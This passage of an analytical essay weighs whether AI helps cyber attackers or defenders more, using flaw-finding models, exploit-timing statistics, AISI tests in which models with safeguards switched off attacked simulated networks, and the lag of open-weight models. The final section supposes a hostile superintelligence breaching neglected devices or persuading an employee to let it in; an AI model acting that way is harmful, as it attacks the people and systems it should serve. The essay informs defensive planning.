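In this model, better search tools have the same effect as more effort, so it predicts that AI will help attackers first and defenders later if nothing else changes. But Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might find the same flaws as one another more often than people do, which would favour the defender. In the extreme case, both sides run the same AI model on the same code and get identical lists of flaws, so the attacker finds no flaw that the defender has missed.

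In some contests, the defender never gains the advantage. If each missile a ship fires has a 90 per cent chance of stopping an incoming one, one in ten attacking missiles gets through on average, or a hundred when each side fires a thousand. The ship cannot solve this by firing many more missiles, because they would get in one another's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left deceptive emails for later research, but these may behave more like missiles than like software flaws. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of fake invoices lets through ten times as many when criminals send ten times as many. Defenders can improve the filter, but they can't exhaust the supply of deceptive emails as they might exhaust the flaws in a program.

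### One hundred flaws

An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The attacker finds 100*p* of them and the defender misses a share 1 − *p*, so the attacker holds on average

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

flaws that nobody has repaired. That is 9 flaws at *p* = 0.1, 25 at 0.5 and about 1 at 0.99. Better searching on both sides makes things worse until each finds half the flaws, and after that it makes things better.

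The calculation assumes that a flaw is gone once the defender finds it. Garfinkel and Dafoe could assume this because they treated everyone with an interest in patching as a single defender. In the hospital example, that defender would be the researcher, the maintainer, the scanner's manufacturer and the technician combined. If only a share *s* of machines install the repairs, the attacker can use an average of 100*p*(1 − *sp*) flaws against a randomly chosen machine.

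| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All machines install repairs | 90% install | Half install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.8 | 50 |

When half the machines install repairs, each improvement in searching for flaws leaves the average machine more exposed, because the attacker can use everything it finds against the unrepaired half. Even when 90 per cent install repairs, the average machine is slightly worse off with near-perfect searching than with poor searching.

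But individual owners can be far from this average. At *p* = 0.99, a machine with every repair has about one usable flaw, while a machine with no repairs has 99. AI would have nearly solved the problem for someone who installs updates promptly, but not for the hospital with the old scanner.

An attacker may also need only one flaw. Even if everyone installs every patch and both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, there is a 63 per cent chance that the attacker has found at least one that the defender missed. If the program is a browser with sealed compartments, so that the attacker needs two flaws, the chance falls to 26 per cent. In practice it would be lower still, because the two flaws would have to be of the right kinds.

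Attackers and defenders also rarely have equal budgets. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker finds 99 of them and the defender finds 90, the attacker knows about ten that the defender missed. If the defender finds 99, the attacker is left with about one, whether it finds 90 of the flaws or all of them. So once defenders have found nearly everything, extra intelligence gains the attacker very little.

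Like Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the example also leaves out new code. They thought the long run would decisively favour defence only if defenders found a large majority of the flaws in their software faster than programmers added new ones. The model also omits searches for flaws before release, which favour the defender.

### From a patch to an attack

A patch can endanger machines that haven't installed it. It changes the part of the program that contains the mistake, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to learn where to look. Someone with little talent for finding flaws can then use the defenders' discoveries against anyone who hasn't updated.

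Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, studied 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had exploited. Attackers exploited 97 of them before a patch existed. Of the other 41, they exploited 12 per cent within a day of the patch, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month. Mandiant found that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

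VulnCheck's figures show a less steady trend. About 27 per cent of the flaws it newly recorded as used by attackers in 2023 were already under attack by the day they became public, compared with about 24 per cent in 2024 and 29 per cent in 2025. Faster patching would not have prevented the first attacks on many of these flaws, because those attacks began before the flaws were disclosed. Both companies count only flaws that attackers used, and attackers never use most flaws, so an ordinary patch is less urgent than these figures suggest.

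Security researchers have changed how they disclose flaws because of this danger. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has normally waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, so people have time to install it. The groups that package Linux for users share a private mailing list, where they can learn of a flaw up to 14 days before it becomes public and prepare fixes together.

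Project Zero's delay protects people only while attackers can't easily work out the details from the patch. Ament, Edelman and Barry's experiment with Firefox suggests that a freely available model can already work them out in some cases. Early warning for packagers becomes more valuable as attackers get faster, because it shortens the time between the first public sign of a flaw and a repair that users can install. It also makes a leak more likely, because more people know about the flaw before it is public.

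### AI attackers in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that they completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests had become too easy to measure them well.

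AISI also has models attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In one called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company's network of about 20 computers and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending these networks, and their designers had planted a route for the attacker to find.

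AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no planted route. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December AISI announced that two models had succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

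Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. The test therefore shows what these models can do to a small network when they already have a foothold and no defenders respond.

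That still describes a lot of real networks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. But he also warned, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

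Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, support his caution. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not break into fully hardened targets. Its success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100 per cent, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 per cent at evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for the older model. If that pattern lasts, watching a network for intruders will remain useful even as its flaws become easier to find.

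Intelligent attackers also gain more than worms do from making many attempts on the same target. Lohn (2025) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that the copies of a worm typically all succeed or all fail against a given target. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working against a hospital, a hundred identical copies still have about a 1 per cent chance between them. If attackers instead make a hundred different attempts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent.

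Defenders can respond by adding layers of protection. If each layer stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. This works only if the layers fail independently, which may be hard to ensure if the same AI model runs all of them.

### Organisations that defend with few resources

Cheap attacks are most dangerous for organisations that few criminals used to bother with. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", meaning those with old software, too few security staff and slow updates. They cite a British government survey in which 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch flaws within hours.

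Murphy and Stone think that neglecting security may have been a sensible gamble for many of these firms. An attack used to need skilled people at most stages, and such people are scarce, can often earn a good living legally, and risk arrest if they turn to crime. Suppose an attack takes £5,000 worth of expert time and brings in £1,000 on average. No rational criminal would attempt it, however weak the victim's defences. If AI cuts the cost to £150, the same attack becomes profitable.

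A real attack would cost more than AISI's $168, which doesn't include getting the first foothold, collecting a ransom or avoiding the police. Still, the NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result should do little to reassure these organisations, because it depends on defenders increasing their investment when attackers do. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose the attacker's chance of finding each flaw rises from 0.1 to 0.99 while the defender's stays at 0.1. The number of unrepaired flaws known to the attacker then rises from 9 to 89. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more on defence only after they have suffered substantial damage.

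Small firms do get some protection without paying for it directly. When Apple or Google secures a product, everyone who uses it benefits. Murphy and Stone accept this but say customers often run enough software and equipment of their own to need their own defences too. A small firm that did all its work on an automatically updated laptop and a large company's online services would have less to worry about, though stolen passwords and fake invoices would still be risks.

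### A lead of four to seven months

Defenders could avoid some of the dangerous period in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model by getting better AI before attackers do. A few companies now control the most capable models, so they can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off users. They can't do this with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

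AISI treats the gap between open-weight and frontier models as time for defenders to prepare. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months on security tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched frontier models from February 2026 on short tasks, and got about as far as one from November 2025 on The Last Ones, a simulated network. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used few simulated networks, and warns that the results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

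Another open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, got further in July. In joint British and American tests, it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), about three months after AISI reported on Mythos Preview. But it was much less reliable than the leading models. When the testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' programs, it never managed to run arbitrary code. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's abilities during 2027.

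A lead of 4 to 7 months is roughly 120 to 210 days. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fully repair a flaw that attackers were known to use, so many organisations could install a patch in time if it came out early in the lead. Much open-source software would still be unpatched when the lead ended, since most of the flaws in Anthropic's May count had no known patch more than five months later. The lead is probably long enough for a company like Mozilla but too short for many volunteer maintainers and for old hospital equipment.

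The lead would also move forward with each new model. If it stayed at five months, attackers using open models could find the flaws that the best defenders could have found five months earlier. A defender that took three months to complete the whole repair process would stay ahead as long as the lead lasted, while one that took eight months would always be three months behind. Shortening repairs by a month would therefore help a defender as much as lengthening the lead by a month, and it doesn't depend on what AI companies release.

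Some attackers will be less far behind defenders than others. A government might build a model as good as the best commercial ones and keep it private, and criminals might steal a model or trick it into helping them. Attackers can also study published patches to find the flaws they fix, which takes less skill than finding flaws without a patch. Defenders benefit from a lead only if they can use the better models. Project Glasswing gave some companies early access to Mythos Preview, but a scanner manufacturer without access would have no lead. Giving more defenders access would help them, but it would also make it more likely that someone given access was an attacker.

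### Equal access, a defender's lead and a hostile superintelligence

If attackers and defenders had equally good AI, optimists such as Schneier would expect a dangerous transition followed by a lasting advantage for defence. Sceptics would expect that advantage to reach only the machines whose owners install the patches, and deception to continue everywhere. Both groups would expect defenders to gain the advantage in a well-maintained browser, but they disagree about how many other systems will be maintained that well.

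The evidence doesn't yet show whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached the same conclusion in February, before Mythos Preview. The tests since then show that attackers' tools have improved very quickly, but AISI's tests used simulated networks with no AI defenders, so they can't show which side gains more when both use such tools.

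If defenders had a lead, optimists would expect them to find and fix the most dangerous flaws before attackers could use comparable models. Sceptics would expect much of the lead to pass before maintainers acted on the reports and owners installed the patches.

A hostile superintelligence is a harder case, because defenders would no longer have the advantage in intelligence that Kurzweil's argument depends on. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula still leaves some hope, because even a perfect searcher can't find more flaws than exist. The superintelligence would find none if defenders had already repaired all 100, but it would find the last one if they had repaired only 99. It could also look for ways in that the formula doesn't count, such as persuading an employee to let it in.

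The optimists' case therefore depends on defenders either finishing most of the work before such a system exists or having other AI they can trust to help them. Buterin expects widely available defensive tools to keep any one party from getting far ahead, while Kokotajlo doubts there will be time. A sceptic would add that a hostile superintelligence could start with an old scanner or a neglected router, rather than the best-defended machines, and look for a connection from there to something more important.
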